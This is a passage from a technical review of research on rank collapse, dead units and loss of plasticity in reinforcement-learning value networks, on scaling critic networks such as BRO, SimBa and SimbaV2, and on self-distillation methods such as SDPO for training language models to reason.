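With rewards and transitions, the new targets may need more directions than the old estimates did. Let c_j be the largest possible increase in round j. Adding up the changes gives

rank after t rounds ≤ initial rank + Σ c_j − Σ (error_j/μ_j).

When the estimates are close to the correct values, the targets are almost the same as the previous estimates. Kumar and colleagues prove that c_j is then zero, so the rank can only fall or stay the same. A network could therefore start to lose rank just as its estimates become accurate. The proof assumes that the network can represent every target exactly, and it doesn't limit c_j further from the solution. In two pairs of runs on the Atari game Seaquest, the change that c_j bounds was generally negative in one pair and small or positive in the other.

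A more basic flaw in the assumed regulariser is that the simplified problem has a rank-one solution with zero error in the first fit, even if the targets are ordinary labels. This is because the network has a single output, and one direction in feature space can represent any one linear value function exactly, as long as the output weights are not all zero. Taken literally, the simplified problem therefore cannot explain why rank should fall gradually, or why bootstrapping should be worse than supervised learning. The evidence that bootstrapping is worse comes from the experiments.

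### Rank loss in trained networks

Most of the Atari experiments are offline, meaning the agent learns only from a fixed collection of recorded play. The recordings come from *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for which several DQN agents played 60 games for 200 million frames each. Kumar and colleagues usually sampled 5% of the recordings for a game, or 2.5 million steps. They measured the effective rank of the 512-unit last hidden layer on batches of 2,048 steps.

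In five games, the effective rank dropped after an initial period of learning, often to between 20 and 100, and the agents' scores generally fell with it. Using four times as much data did not prevent the drop, and neither did replacing DQN with CQL, an algorithm that lowers the estimated values of actions the recorded data do not support. Kumar and colleagues concluded that a mismatch between the agent's behaviour and the data was not the cause.

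More training on the same data made the problem worse. In a 16-by-16 grid world, 200 gradient steps per round led to a lower rank than 10 steps. When DQN played the games and collected its own data, raising the number of gradient steps per step of play made the rank fall sooner and the scores worse. With soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous control, more gradient steps lowered the rank and worsened performance on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. In simpler robot tasks, however, more gradient steps raised the rank and the agents did well.

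The effect of gradient steps fits the deep linear analysis better than the kernel analysis. In a deep linear network, longer training widens the gap between the large singular values and the small ones. In the kernel model, more steps per round amount to a smaller λ, so when every state leads to itself, the estimates should end up closer to the true values.

Several controls tested whether bootstrapping was responsible.

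| Training targets | Task | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped, with a fixed policy | Atari | Fell |
| Bootstrapped, with new random weights in every round | Grid world | Fell |
| Total rewards observed in the recordings | Atari | Rose, then levelled off |
| Exact values of the agent's current policy | Grid world | Did not fall significantly |
| Exact values of the best policy | Grid world | Stayed much higher than with bootstrapping |

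The first control rules out changes in the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, as a necessary cause. The second rules out a bad starting point inherited from earlier rounds. The third is the most direct test of bootstrapping on Atari, but observed rewards are noisier than a network's predictions, and a network may need more directions to fit the noise. The exact values in the grid world contain no such noise and also prevented the collapse. Together, the controls are good evidence that bootstrapped targets lower the rank in these tasks.

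They do not establish which part of bootstrapping does so. *DR3* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by three of the same four authors and others, reports that when every next action came from the recorded data, the features of successive states behaved much as they do in supervised training. In that case, the kernel recurrence needs no values from outside the training data.

The 2020 study also used the grid world to test whether low-rank features are less useful. It computed the exact values of the best policy and fitted them with a weighted sum of the network's features. The error of this fit rose as the rank fell, so the features had lost information that the output layer needed. When each state had its own input unit, the rank fell by only about five, the error decreased and the agent learned a good policy.

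Low rank can help in some parts of the problem. In *Harnessing Structures for Value-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that the table of values, with one row per state and one column per action, often has low rank, and that algorithms can learn better by exploiting this. The rank of the table cannot exceed the number of actions, whereas the features have to support a series of changing targets.

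### A penalty on uneven features

If the loss of rank causes the poor performance, preventing it should help. Effective rank changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Kumar and colleagues used a substitute in the 2020 study. They added 0.001 times

(largest singular value)² − (smallest singular value)²

to the training loss, computing the singular values from the features of each training batch. The penalty is zero when all the singular values are equal. It generally raised the effective rank on Atari, and in the grid world it turned the collapse into a gradual decline that levelled off.

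The table shows how the penalty changed scores on 16 Atari games. Rainbow is an improved version of DQN, which in this test took four gradient steps per step of play.

| Setting | Algorithm | Games improved | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, 5% of the recordings | DQN | 16 of 16 | +74.5% |
| Offline, 5% of the recordings | CQL | 11 of 16 | +14.1% |
| Online | Rainbow | 12 of 16 | +20.6% |
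| Online | DQN | Not given | −11.5% |

The largest gain, 74.5%, is for an algorithm that does badly on small offline data sets, so part of it reflects a low starting score. CQL is a better test because it was designed for this setting, and its gain was much smaller. The team also chose the strength of the penalty using five of the 16 games. The loss for online DQN is the hardest result to explain if low rank is the main problem, because the team had found a collapse in that setting too.

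The gains might also come from limiting the size of the features, which could stabilise training in its own right. Halving all the features divides the penalty by four without changing their effective rank, so the penalty can be lowered by shrinking the features as well as by making them more even. Telling the two effects apart would require an experiment that changed size and rank separately. Kumar and colleagues describe the penalty as treating a symptom of implicit under-parameterisation, not its root cause.

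## Tests of the rank explanation, 2021–2026

If low effective rank makes agents play badly, networks with a higher rank should usually score better, whatever settings produced them. In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested this on a far wider range of networks than the 2020 study of rank collapse covered.

### A wider sweep

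Their agents learned from fixed recordings of the small diagnostic problems of bsuite, Atari games, and a DeepMind Lab level that requires memory. In the largest Atari experiments, they trained DQN for 20 million gradient steps, ten times the usual number. One set of runs used 12 learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01, and another used 128 variations in activation function, data-set size, additional losses and other settings.

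In a narrow sweep with one algorithm, small batches and a few standard learning rates, agents with a higher effective rank scored better. In a wide sweep, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with collapsed features scored as well as the best networks in the narrow sweep, while others with a high rank played badly.

Other training methods gave more counterexamples. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions by supervised learning, produced features of much higher rank than DQN's but lower scores. A heavily weighted additional loss that teaches the network to recognise altered copies of the same screen prevented the rank collapse, but scores got worse. In another experiment, the team froze a partly trained agent, let it keep playing, and trained a copy on the resulting data. When the copy learned to predict the observed total rewards, its rank rose while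 its score fell.

The association between rank and score depended strongly on the activation function. Gulcehre and colleagues compared 256 configurations on the games Asterix and Gravitar. On Gravitar, ReLU networks with above-median rank had a normalised score 1.15 higher than those below the median, but for tanh networks the difference was 0.19. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the rank of a 512-unit layer by an average of 67 but did not reliably improve scores.

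Dead units probably explain why rank matters more in ReLU networks. A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero for every input. It then receives no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Dead units add nothing to the rank of the features, so a layer of 512 units with 400 dead ones has a rank of at most 112. Larger learning rates and smaller batches each produced more dead units. Low rank and poor play may therefore be correlated because dead units cause both.

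Learning rate also makes rank harder to interpret, because rank was low at both the smallest and the largest learning rates. Gulcehre and colleagues explain this with three phases of training. In the first, the rank drops within a handful of updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the agent learns simple behaviour. Few units are dead at this point, and the drop does no harm. The rank then rises as the agent learns to score well. In the third phase, which does not always occur, many units die, the rank collapses again, often to 1, and the score usually falls with it. A network with a very small learning rate may still be in the first phase when one with a large learning rate has reached the third, so a network that has barely learned can have the same low rank as one that has deteriorated.

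The study refutes effective rank as a general guide to performance, but it does not show that collapse is harmless. Nobody can set a network's rank directly, so the researchers sorted networks by the rank they ended up with, and acknowledged that other factors could affect both rank and score. A narrower version of the 2020 claim still holds: in ReLU networks that train for a long time on bootstrapped targets, a severe late collapse often accompanies a loss of performance.

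### Features of successive states

Gulcehre and colleagues suspected that the late collapse begins with errors in the estimated values of actions missing from the recordings. Kumar and colleagues had already found, in the 2021 DR3 paper, that such actions change what a network learns. They measured the dot product between the features φ of one situation–action pair and the features φ′ of the next. A dot product grows if the two lists of features become more aligned or their numbers get larger.

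They trained networks on 1% of the recorded play from two Atari games, with four kinds of target.

| Training method | Next action used in the target | Feature dot products |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on observed total rewards | None | Levelled off at a low value |
| Offline SARSA | The action in the recording | Levelled off |
| TD-learning | Average over actions the recorded player might have taken | Kept rising |
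| Q-learning | The action with the highest estimated value | Kept rising |

The comparison between offline SARSA and TD-learning is the most informative. Both bootstrap and estimate the value of the recorded player's behaviour, so their targets agree on average. But TD-learning uses estimates for some pairs that the network never trains on, so bootstrapping alone does not cause the rise in the dot products. The rise was also not just a side effect of exploding values, because the dot products kept growing in the Q-learning runs after the average value estimate levelled off.

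A large dot product makes learning unstable. Suppose that only the output weights change, and let e be the target minus the current estimate. A gradient step of size η raises the estimate by ηe‖φ‖², but it also raises the target by γηe(φ · φ′), because the same weights compute both. The new error is

e × (1 − η(‖φ‖² − γφ · φ′)).

With γ = 0.99 and identical features, the target moves almost as fast as the estimate, and the error shrinks at 1% of the rate in ordinary regression. If φ′ points the same way as φ but is 10% longer, γφ · φ′ is 1.089‖φ‖² and the error grows with every step. Kumar and colleagues proved a version of this for whole data sets. TD-learning with fixed features fails to converge if the sum of the dot products is at least 1/γ times the sum of the squared lengths ‖φ‖². This condition cannot hold if each next pair is also a training pair and each appears once, because the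 sum of the dot products then can't exceed the sum of the squared lengths.

### How noise in the gradient could cause it

The proposed explanation for the growth starts from the bias that gradient noise produces in supervised learning, which makes diagonal linear networks favour sparse solutions. Let g be the gradient of the network's output at one input with respect to all the weights, and H the matrix of second derivatives.

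Suppose noise shifts the weights by a small random amount ν away from an exact fit. In ordinary regression, the shift creates an error of g · ν and changes the output's gradient from g to about g + Hν. The next update is proportional to minus the error times the new gradient, so it contains the term −Hν(g · ν). Positive and negative shifts don't cancel in this term, because ν appears twice. If the shifts are equally large in all directions, the term's average is proportional to −Hg, which is the direction that reduces ‖g‖² fastest. Noise therefore moves the network slowly towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to the weights. In supervised learning, these solutions tend to be simpler and to predict better.

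With a bootstrapped target, the error also depends on the value of the next pair, whose gradient is g′. The shift now creates an error of (g − γg′) · ν, but the update still multiplies it by the gradient of the current value alone. The average drift becomes proportional to

−Hg + γHg′.

The second term is the direction that increases g · g′ fastest with g′ held fixed. For the output weights, g is φ, so this term favours larger dot products between the features of successive pairs.

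The shrinking term also acts on the next pair's gradient when that pair is in the training data. In the extreme case where a pair leads back to itself, g′ = g and the drift is −(1 − γ)Hg, which still reduces sensitivity. No shrinking term acts directly on a pair that appears only in targets. The theory therefore predicts the difference between offline SARSA and TD-learning.

The theorem applies only near an exact fit, and the real noise in stochastic gradient descent is unknown. However, Kumar and colleagues observed the predicted drift away from good solutions when they started DQN and CQL from a network that played well and had small dot products. The scores fell immediately and the dot products rose, while the training loss remained small.

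### The DR3 penalty

DR3 adds a multiple of the sum of φ · φ′ to the training loss to counteract the extra term. This simple version accounts for only the output weights and assumes equal noise in all directions. A version derived for label noise required much more computation but gave nearly identical learning curves on four of five Atari games.

The table gives normalised scores. REM is a variant of DQN that trains several value estimates on shared features. The Atari scores are averages over all of training, and the others are from the end of training. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. In the kitchen tasks, a simulated robot arm must complete several household actions.

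| Task | Base method | Without DR3 | With DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Atari games, 1% of recordings | CQL | 43.7 | 56.9 |
| 17 Atari games, 1% of recordings | REM | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| 17 Atari games, 5% of recordings | CQL | 78.1 | 105.7 |
| 17 Atari games, 5% of recordings | REM | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| AntMaze, medium maze ("play" data) | CQL | 16.0 | 71.3 |
| AntMaze, large maze ("play" data) | CQL | 0.3 | 26.3 |
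| Kitchen, "partial" data | CQL | 20.7 | 40.7 |
| Kitchen, "mixed" data | CQL | 27.7 | 37.0 |

DR3 also helped a simulated arm learn two manipulation tasks from camera images. The gains are large, but the tests favour a method that prevents deterioration, because the networks trained for two to three times as many steps as usual. The AntMaze runs also used three times the usual learning rate. Each robot result is an average of only three runs.

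DR3 usually prevented the rank from collapsing, although its penalty has no rank term. With REM, however, DR3 lowered the rank and still raised the scores. REM's features had a high rank but large dot products, so the dot products were the better warning sign here.

It is less clear that alignment between features causes the damage. On Atari, the features of successive pairs pointed in almost the same direction throughout training, so their dot product was close to the product of their lengths. A penalty on the dot product can therefore work largely by shrinking the features, a problem it shares with the earlier penalty on uneven singular values. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the features became less aligned during training while their dot products grew. Kumar and colleagues conclude that size and alignment both contribute.

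### Rank, dead units and the ability to learn

Later work has mostly asked, more specifically, why networks become worse at learning new targets, a problem called loss of plasticity. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, measured it by taking networks from different points in an agent's training and giving each 2,000 steps to fit new random targets. The agents had learned simple games in which the reward depended on recognising images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Feature rank, the number of dead units and the size of the weights all failed as general explanations, since each was associated with better plasticity in some tasks and worse in others. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) likewise found that none of the earlier explanations, including falling rank, was sufficient in every setting it tested.

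One reason may be that plasticity loss has several independent causes. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to fit random numbers plus a constant, then gave them new random numbers to fit. The larger the constant, the more slowly the networks learned the new targets, even though the first task never changed and involved no bootstrapping. The networks had stored the constant in a single direction of their features, which became much larger than the others. This matters for value networks because their estimates usually grow as an agent improves.

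It could also lower the effective rank without destroying any features. If 100 directions each have a singular value of 1, the effective rank is 99. If one of those values grows to 10,000, it makes up more than 99% of the total and the effective rank falls to 1, although the other 99 are unchanged.

In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate rank collapse from growing Q-values in 612 training runs on simulated robots. They used unusually wide value networks without normalisation, and took several gradient steps per step of experience. On HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the units became dormant, meaning their average output was tiny compared with others in the layer, but the agents kept improving. On Walker2d and Ant, some runs diverged while others with identical settings did not. The table shows how well three measurements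 early in training predicted which runs would diverge, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measurement after 15,000 steps | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Rank predicted divergence about as well as value growth did, but the fall in rank may have been a consequence of that growth. In 24 runs with more frequent measurements, rank fell noticeably in 14, typically 500 steps after the values had begun to climb. Rank collapse may still have hurt performance on HalfCheetah, where periodically resetting the value network led to higher scores in all six paired runs.

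Changing the number of live units is a more direct test than measuring it. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied Atari agents whose image-processing layers kept their random starting weights. Some reached expert play in Pong with only 3 to 8 of the next layer's 64 units alive, though they learned slowly. Subtracting the average screen from every input kept at least 59 units alive and made learning more than ten times as fast. In Breakout, it also kept more units alive but did not clearly improve scores. A much smaller learning rate for that layer also kept more units alive in Breakout, but scores fell, perhaps because the layer learned too slowly.

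Supervised experiments have produced similar exceptions. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) trained networks on a long series of image-classification tasks. With a low learning rate, a network lost no plasticity although 48.6% of the units in its last hidden layer were dead. With a higher rate, limiting the size of the weights preserved plasticity even though 91.3% of the units in the first hidden layer died.

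Some evidence does link dormant units to the loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found that methods that stop units from dying greatly reduce this loss, and it counts dead units as one of the causes. In *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), dormant units became more common in ordinary agents as their scores fell, while resetting parts of the network kept the dormant share nearly flat over 400 million steps. But this method also limits the size of the weights, so its success can't be attributed to reduced dormancy alone. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) reports that resetting dormant units failed to restore learning in a newer architecture with layer normalisation, and proposes identifying inactive units by their gradients instead.

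There is now strong evidence that neither low rank nor dead units explain poor learning in general, though either may do harm in particular networks. No experiment has changed the rank alone. The main rival explanation is the curvature of the loss, which Lyle and colleagues pointed to in 2023. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) attributes poor learning to the loss curving in fewer directions. Curvature is hard to separate from rank and dead units, because a dead ReLU unit removes a feature and also flattens the loss with respect to all its incoming weights. Gulcehre and colleagues found that about 90% of the curvatures in a small ReLU network were close to zero, and attributed this to dead units.

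## Self-distillation and larger networks as tools in reinforcement learning, 2020–2026

In supervised learning, a student network can outperform its teacher, and a very large network can predict better than a small one. Neither benefit carries over automatically to reinforcement learning. Value networks are repeatedly refit to their own estimates, which often does harm, and for years larger value networks tended to produce worse agents. Since 2020, researchers have tried to get both benefits by copying agents into new networks and by redesigning networks so that increasing their size improves performance.

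### Copying an agent into a fresh network

An agent's training data change as it learns, because a better agent reaches new situations. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the early data have a lasting effect on the network. They first tested this on CIFAR-10, where they could control the data exactly. They trained residual networks for 2,500 epochs, altering the training set during the first 1,000 and using the full, correct set for the remaining 1,500.

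| Training set in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn every epoch and gradually corrected | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, fixed and gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Small subset, gradually enlarged | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks fitted the final training set almost perfectly, but 1,500 epochs of training on correct data did not restore their test accuracy. Igl and colleagues then trained new networks from random weights on the classes that the earlier networks predicted for the training images. The new networks reached the same test accuracy as a network trained on unaltered data.

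This gain came from discarding the old weights, not from softer targets or extra shrinkage. The damaged networks classified about 99.8% of the training images correctly, so their students were in effect training from scratch on clean labels.

Igl and colleagues suggest that a network tends to reuse old features that are good enough for the new data, even if better ones are possible. To test this, they trained networks on altered data for 700 epochs, then on correct data for another 800. They measured the usefulness of the early features by fitting only a new output layer to the correct data. Early features that gave about 30% test accuracy did little lasting harm, but those that gave about 60% led to a marked drop in final accuracy. Since networks with almost useless early features recovered well, dead units are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. The features of the damaged networks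 also varied in more directions than those of the others, which is the opposite of a rank collapse.

An agent cannot simply start again from random weights, because it needs data that suit its current level of play. The method that Igl and colleagues propose, Iterated Relearning (ITER), keeps the agent's behaviour but replaces its network:

1. Train the agent with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.
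2. Train a new network, starting from random weights, to match the agent's action probabilities and value estimates in the situations it visits.
3. Replace the old network with the new one, continue training, and repeat.

During step 2, the student also learns from the rewards, and the weight on copying the teacher gradually falls to zero. Leaving out the reward terms made the results worse. The teacher keeps learning during this step, and the student usually trains on the same batches to avoid collecting extra data.

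The experiments added ITER to PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. ITER improved scores on Multiroom, a navigation task, especially in layouts with many rooms, and sped up learning on a box-pushing puzzle. The most direct test of generalisation used six ProcGen games, with 500 levels for training and new levels for testing. ITER raised the average test score even though the agents already used weight decay. In one game, Climber, it improved play on new levels but not on the training levels, as expected if the new network had learned better features.

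Unlike bootstrapping, ITER's copying step uses the teacher's outputs for the same situation, so it does not spread errors from one situation to another. Bootstrapping also keeps the old weights, and with them any damaged features. Copying alone could still suppress weak patterns a little more each time, as in pure self-distillation, but the agent in ITER keeps receiving new data and rewards, which can restore what a copy has lost. The agent's value estimates still depend on bootstrapping between copies.

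### Why larger value networks failed

Many algorithms for continuous control, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates their value. In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) enlarged plain SAC networks from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters, and the agents performed worse on three simulated humanoid tasks.

Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, recorded what happens inside such critics. The table shows their results for three critic designs on a simulated dog, all using the same learning algorithm. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch its input. BroNet is their own design.

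| Critic | Final score | Gradient size | Average value estimate | Error on bootstrapped targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 167 | 96,100 | 120,000 | 60,300,000 |
| Spectral normalisation | 73.5 | 88 | 154 | 43,100 |
| BroNet | 763.5 | 35.5 | 58 | 0.38 |

An episode of these tasks yields at most 1,000 points, so the plain critic's estimates were impossibly high. They were also far from the critic's own targets, so the critic was not overfitting in the usual sense.

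### Critics that improve with size

BroNet applies layer normalisation after every fully connected layer, which rescales the layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. It also uses residual blocks, which add their input to the output of their inner layers, so signals and gradients can bypass those layers. The full algorithm, BRO, adds weight decay, periodic resets of all the weights and more adventurous exploration. BroNet performed poorly in standard SAC without these additions.

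BRO's usual critic has about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times as many as a typical SAC model. Nauman and colleagues tried critics from 0.55 million to 26 million parameters and found that performance levelled off at about 5 million. Adding parameters helped more than adding gradient steps. A 26-million-parameter critic trained with one gradient step per environment step clearly outperformed a small critic trained with 15, and took a third of the time. Enlarging the actor did not help.

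SimBa is a simpler design that standardises the inputs, passes them through residual blocks with layer normalisation, and normalises once more before the output. With it, SAC kept improving as the networks grew to 17 million parameters. Swapping the plain networks for SimBa raised the average score on seven hard dog and humanoid tasks by 570 points.

Largely the same team developed its successor, SimbaV2, described in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025). SimbaV2 replaces layer normalisation with a stricter rule that keeps the features and most of the weights at a fixed length. Its critic predicts probabilities for a range of possible values and is trained with cross-entropy, instead of predicting a single value and being trained with squared error. The slope of squared error grows with the size of the error, whereas the slope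 of cross-entropy with respect to each of the critic's outputs never exceeds 1.

The table gives normalised scores averaged over 57 control tasks.

| Design | At most 2 updates per step | At least 8 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| BRO | 0.731 | 0.807 |
| SimBa | 0.780 | 0.818 |
| SimbaV2 | 0.892 | 0.911 |
| SimbaV2 with squared error | 0.846 | – |
| SimbaV2 without normalised input length | 0.809 | – |

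The new loss accounts for less than half of SimbaV2's improvement over SimBa. A version with the new loss and scaled rewards but without the stricter normalisation did not benefit from more updates. As the critic grew from 0.3 million to 17.8 million parameters on five hard humanoid tasks, SimBa's performance levelled off while SimbaV2's kept improving.

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, increased depth instead of width. Using residual blocks and layer normalisation, they went from the usual 4 layers to 64, and in some tests to 1,024. Their agents receive no rewards or demonstrations and learn to reach whatever goal they are given. The critic learns to identify which goal in a batch of candidates the agent reached later in the same run.

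Deeper networks performed two to five times better than 4-layer ones on robot-arm tasks and over 50 times better on some humanoid tasks. The score counts how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spends near its goal, so a 50-fold gain is possible only if the 4-layer agent spent at most 20 steps there. Performance often rose in jumps as layers were added. A humanoid controlled by a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the goal, one with 16 layers walked upright, and one with 256 learned to vault over a wall. Depth also used parameters more efficiently than width, since 8 layers of 256 units beat 4 layers of 2,048.

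The critic's targets are goals that the agent actually reached and contain none of the network's own estimates, so the task resembles supervised classification. The result therefore does not show that depth makes bootstrapping safe.

### Implicit regularisation or easier optimisation?

The case for implicit regularisation comes from the SimBa study, in which Lee and colleagues fed a grid of two-dimensional inputs to untrained networks and measured how rapidly the outputs varied. Designs with smoother outputs scored higher after training and gained more from extra parameters. On the seven hard tasks, residual connections alone added 50 points to a plain network, layer normalisation alone added 150, and the complete design added 550. SimBa's advantage also grew with the number of inputs, which might happen if a preference for smooth functions prevents overfitting.

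This evidence is only a correlation across a few designs. The smoothness score is measured on untrained networks with artificial inputs, and the layers that raise it also steady the gradients. The SimbaV2 study attributes the gains mainly to stable training. A layer learns more slowly as its weights grow, because a step of the same size turns a longer weight vector less. A step of size 0.01 can turn a vector of length 1 by about 0.6 degrees, but one of length 10 by only 0.06. In SimBa, the ratio of gradient size to weight size rose in the early layers and fell in the output layers, while in SimbaV2 it stayed steady in both.

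The evidence supports easier optimisation better than implicit regularisation. Implicit regularisation, like the explanation of the second fall in double descent, concerns the choice between solutions that fit the data, but the plain critics in the dog tasks never fit theirs. SimbaV2 also fixes the length of its weight vectors by design, so this part of its regularisation is explicit. A preference for smooth functions may still help once training is stable, but showing this would require comparing large critics that fit their targets equally well.

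### Language models as their own teachers

In 2026, self-distillation became a popular way to train language models to reason. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced SDPO as an alternative to GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to a question and checks whether each is correct. Every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer then gets the same score, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

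In SDPO, the model writes an answer and then acts as its own teacher, with extra information in its prompt, such as an error message or a correct answer from another attempt. The teacher assigns probabilities to the tokens of the existing answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the token's score is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities were lower than the student's mainly in the part of the code that included n.

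The theory of repeated refitting does not directly apply here, because the learning signal comes from the extra information. Without that information, a teacher with the student's current weights would give the same probabilities as the student, and the gradient would be zero.

When the teacher always used the student's latest weights, accuracy on coding problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged, a problem familiar from value networks. Accuracy was 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start and 49.3% with one that slowly followed the student.

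The main results are for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. On science questions and tool use, Hübotter and colleagues report averages over two models of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. Chemistry accounts for about nine tenths of that difference, and GRPO did better in biology. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, which the team interpreted as more efficient reasoning.

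### The cost of confident answers

In March 2026, Kim, Luo and colleagues interpreted the shorter answers less favourably in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* A model given the solution has little need to write "wait" or "maybe", but a model without it may need to express such doubt to find a mistake in its first idea.

In one experiment, researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 maths problems that it usually got wrong. Without help, it wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer, including 183 words that expressed uncertainty, and got 30% right. With the full solution in its prompt, it wrote about 1,900 tokens, including 9 such words, and got 98% right. The researchers then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers, either unaided or guided. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths contest, fell from 54.8% to 51.0%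 after training on the unaided answers and to 20.2% after training on the guided ones. The guided answers were also about six times shorter, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of including fewer reasoning steps.

SDPO caused similar harm. When the teacher saw full solutions, the model's accuracy fell by about 40% on the AIME and about 15% on another contest, while GRPO improved it slightly on both. Removing the long reasoning from the teacher's copy of the solution reduced the damage.

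Whether extra information in the teacher's prompt harms the student's reasoning also depends on the training loss. Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, trained Qwen3-8B on competition maths with a teacher whose prompt included full solutions. With a standard loss, accuracy on new problems from the same source rose from 61.4% to 84.1%, but the average on four other maths tests fell from 51.9% to 43.8%. Their loss weights each token by the square root of the product of the student's and teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.01, the weight is about 0.09 instead of the standard 0.9, so training pushes the student less towards a token it has no basis for predicting. A second term limits how far the student's predictions drift from those of a recent version. With both changes, accuracy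 was 82.7% on the first test and averaged 60.5% on the other four, compared with 80.9% and 53.6% for GRPO.

### Problems the model has not seen

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (October 2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues found a flaw in the coding result. Hübotter and colleagues had trained and tested on the same programming problems, withholding only half of the test cases that check each program. Adhinarta and colleagues instead split the problems into two halves and trained on one. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 training steps.

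| Model | GRPO, unseen problems | SDPO, unseen problems | SDPO, training problems with new test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

New test cases are a weak check, because a program that solves a problem usually passes all of them. SDPO's lead on the training problems was also partly due to faster learning. It was ahead after 80 steps, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps with the two Qwen models.

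Models trained with SDPO or GRPO on a science subject or tool use reached similar average accuracy in the area they were trained on, 66.1% with SDPO and 67.0% with GRPO. But training on one science subject with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other areas by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. After training on tool use, accuracy in the other areas rose slightly with SDPO and fell slightly with GRPO.

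Adhinarta and colleagues also examined OPSD, a related method for maths in which the teacher sees a written solution. In the original version, the teacher also runs in "thinking" mode, reasoning at length before answering, and the student does not. OPSD raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B without thinking mode from 19.3% to 33.1% on three maths contests. Accuracy was 33.2% when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem, and 44.6% when it saw no solution. When the teacher had the right solution but ran without thinking mode, accuracy was 19.5%. The gain came from the student learning to reason at length, and the solution contributed nothing.

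They then compared the direction of each method's first update with the direction that would most increase reward on unseen problems. A small enough step raises this reward if the cosine similarity between the two directions is positive, and lowers it if the similarity is negative. On coding with Qwen3-8B, the similarity was 0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. SDPO's gradients consistently pointed in a harmful direction, varying very little between runs. For Qwen3-14B, SDPO's similarity was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

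These experiments cover two methods and do not include the modified loss of Jukić and Titov. They also cover only models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Hübotter and colleagues had found that SDPO's advantage grew with model size, though they measured it on the training problems. The October results have little bearing on another use of SDPO, in which a model trains on a single hard problem until it solves it and does not have to generalise to other problems. On very difficult coding problems, Hübotter and colleagues found solutions this way with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.
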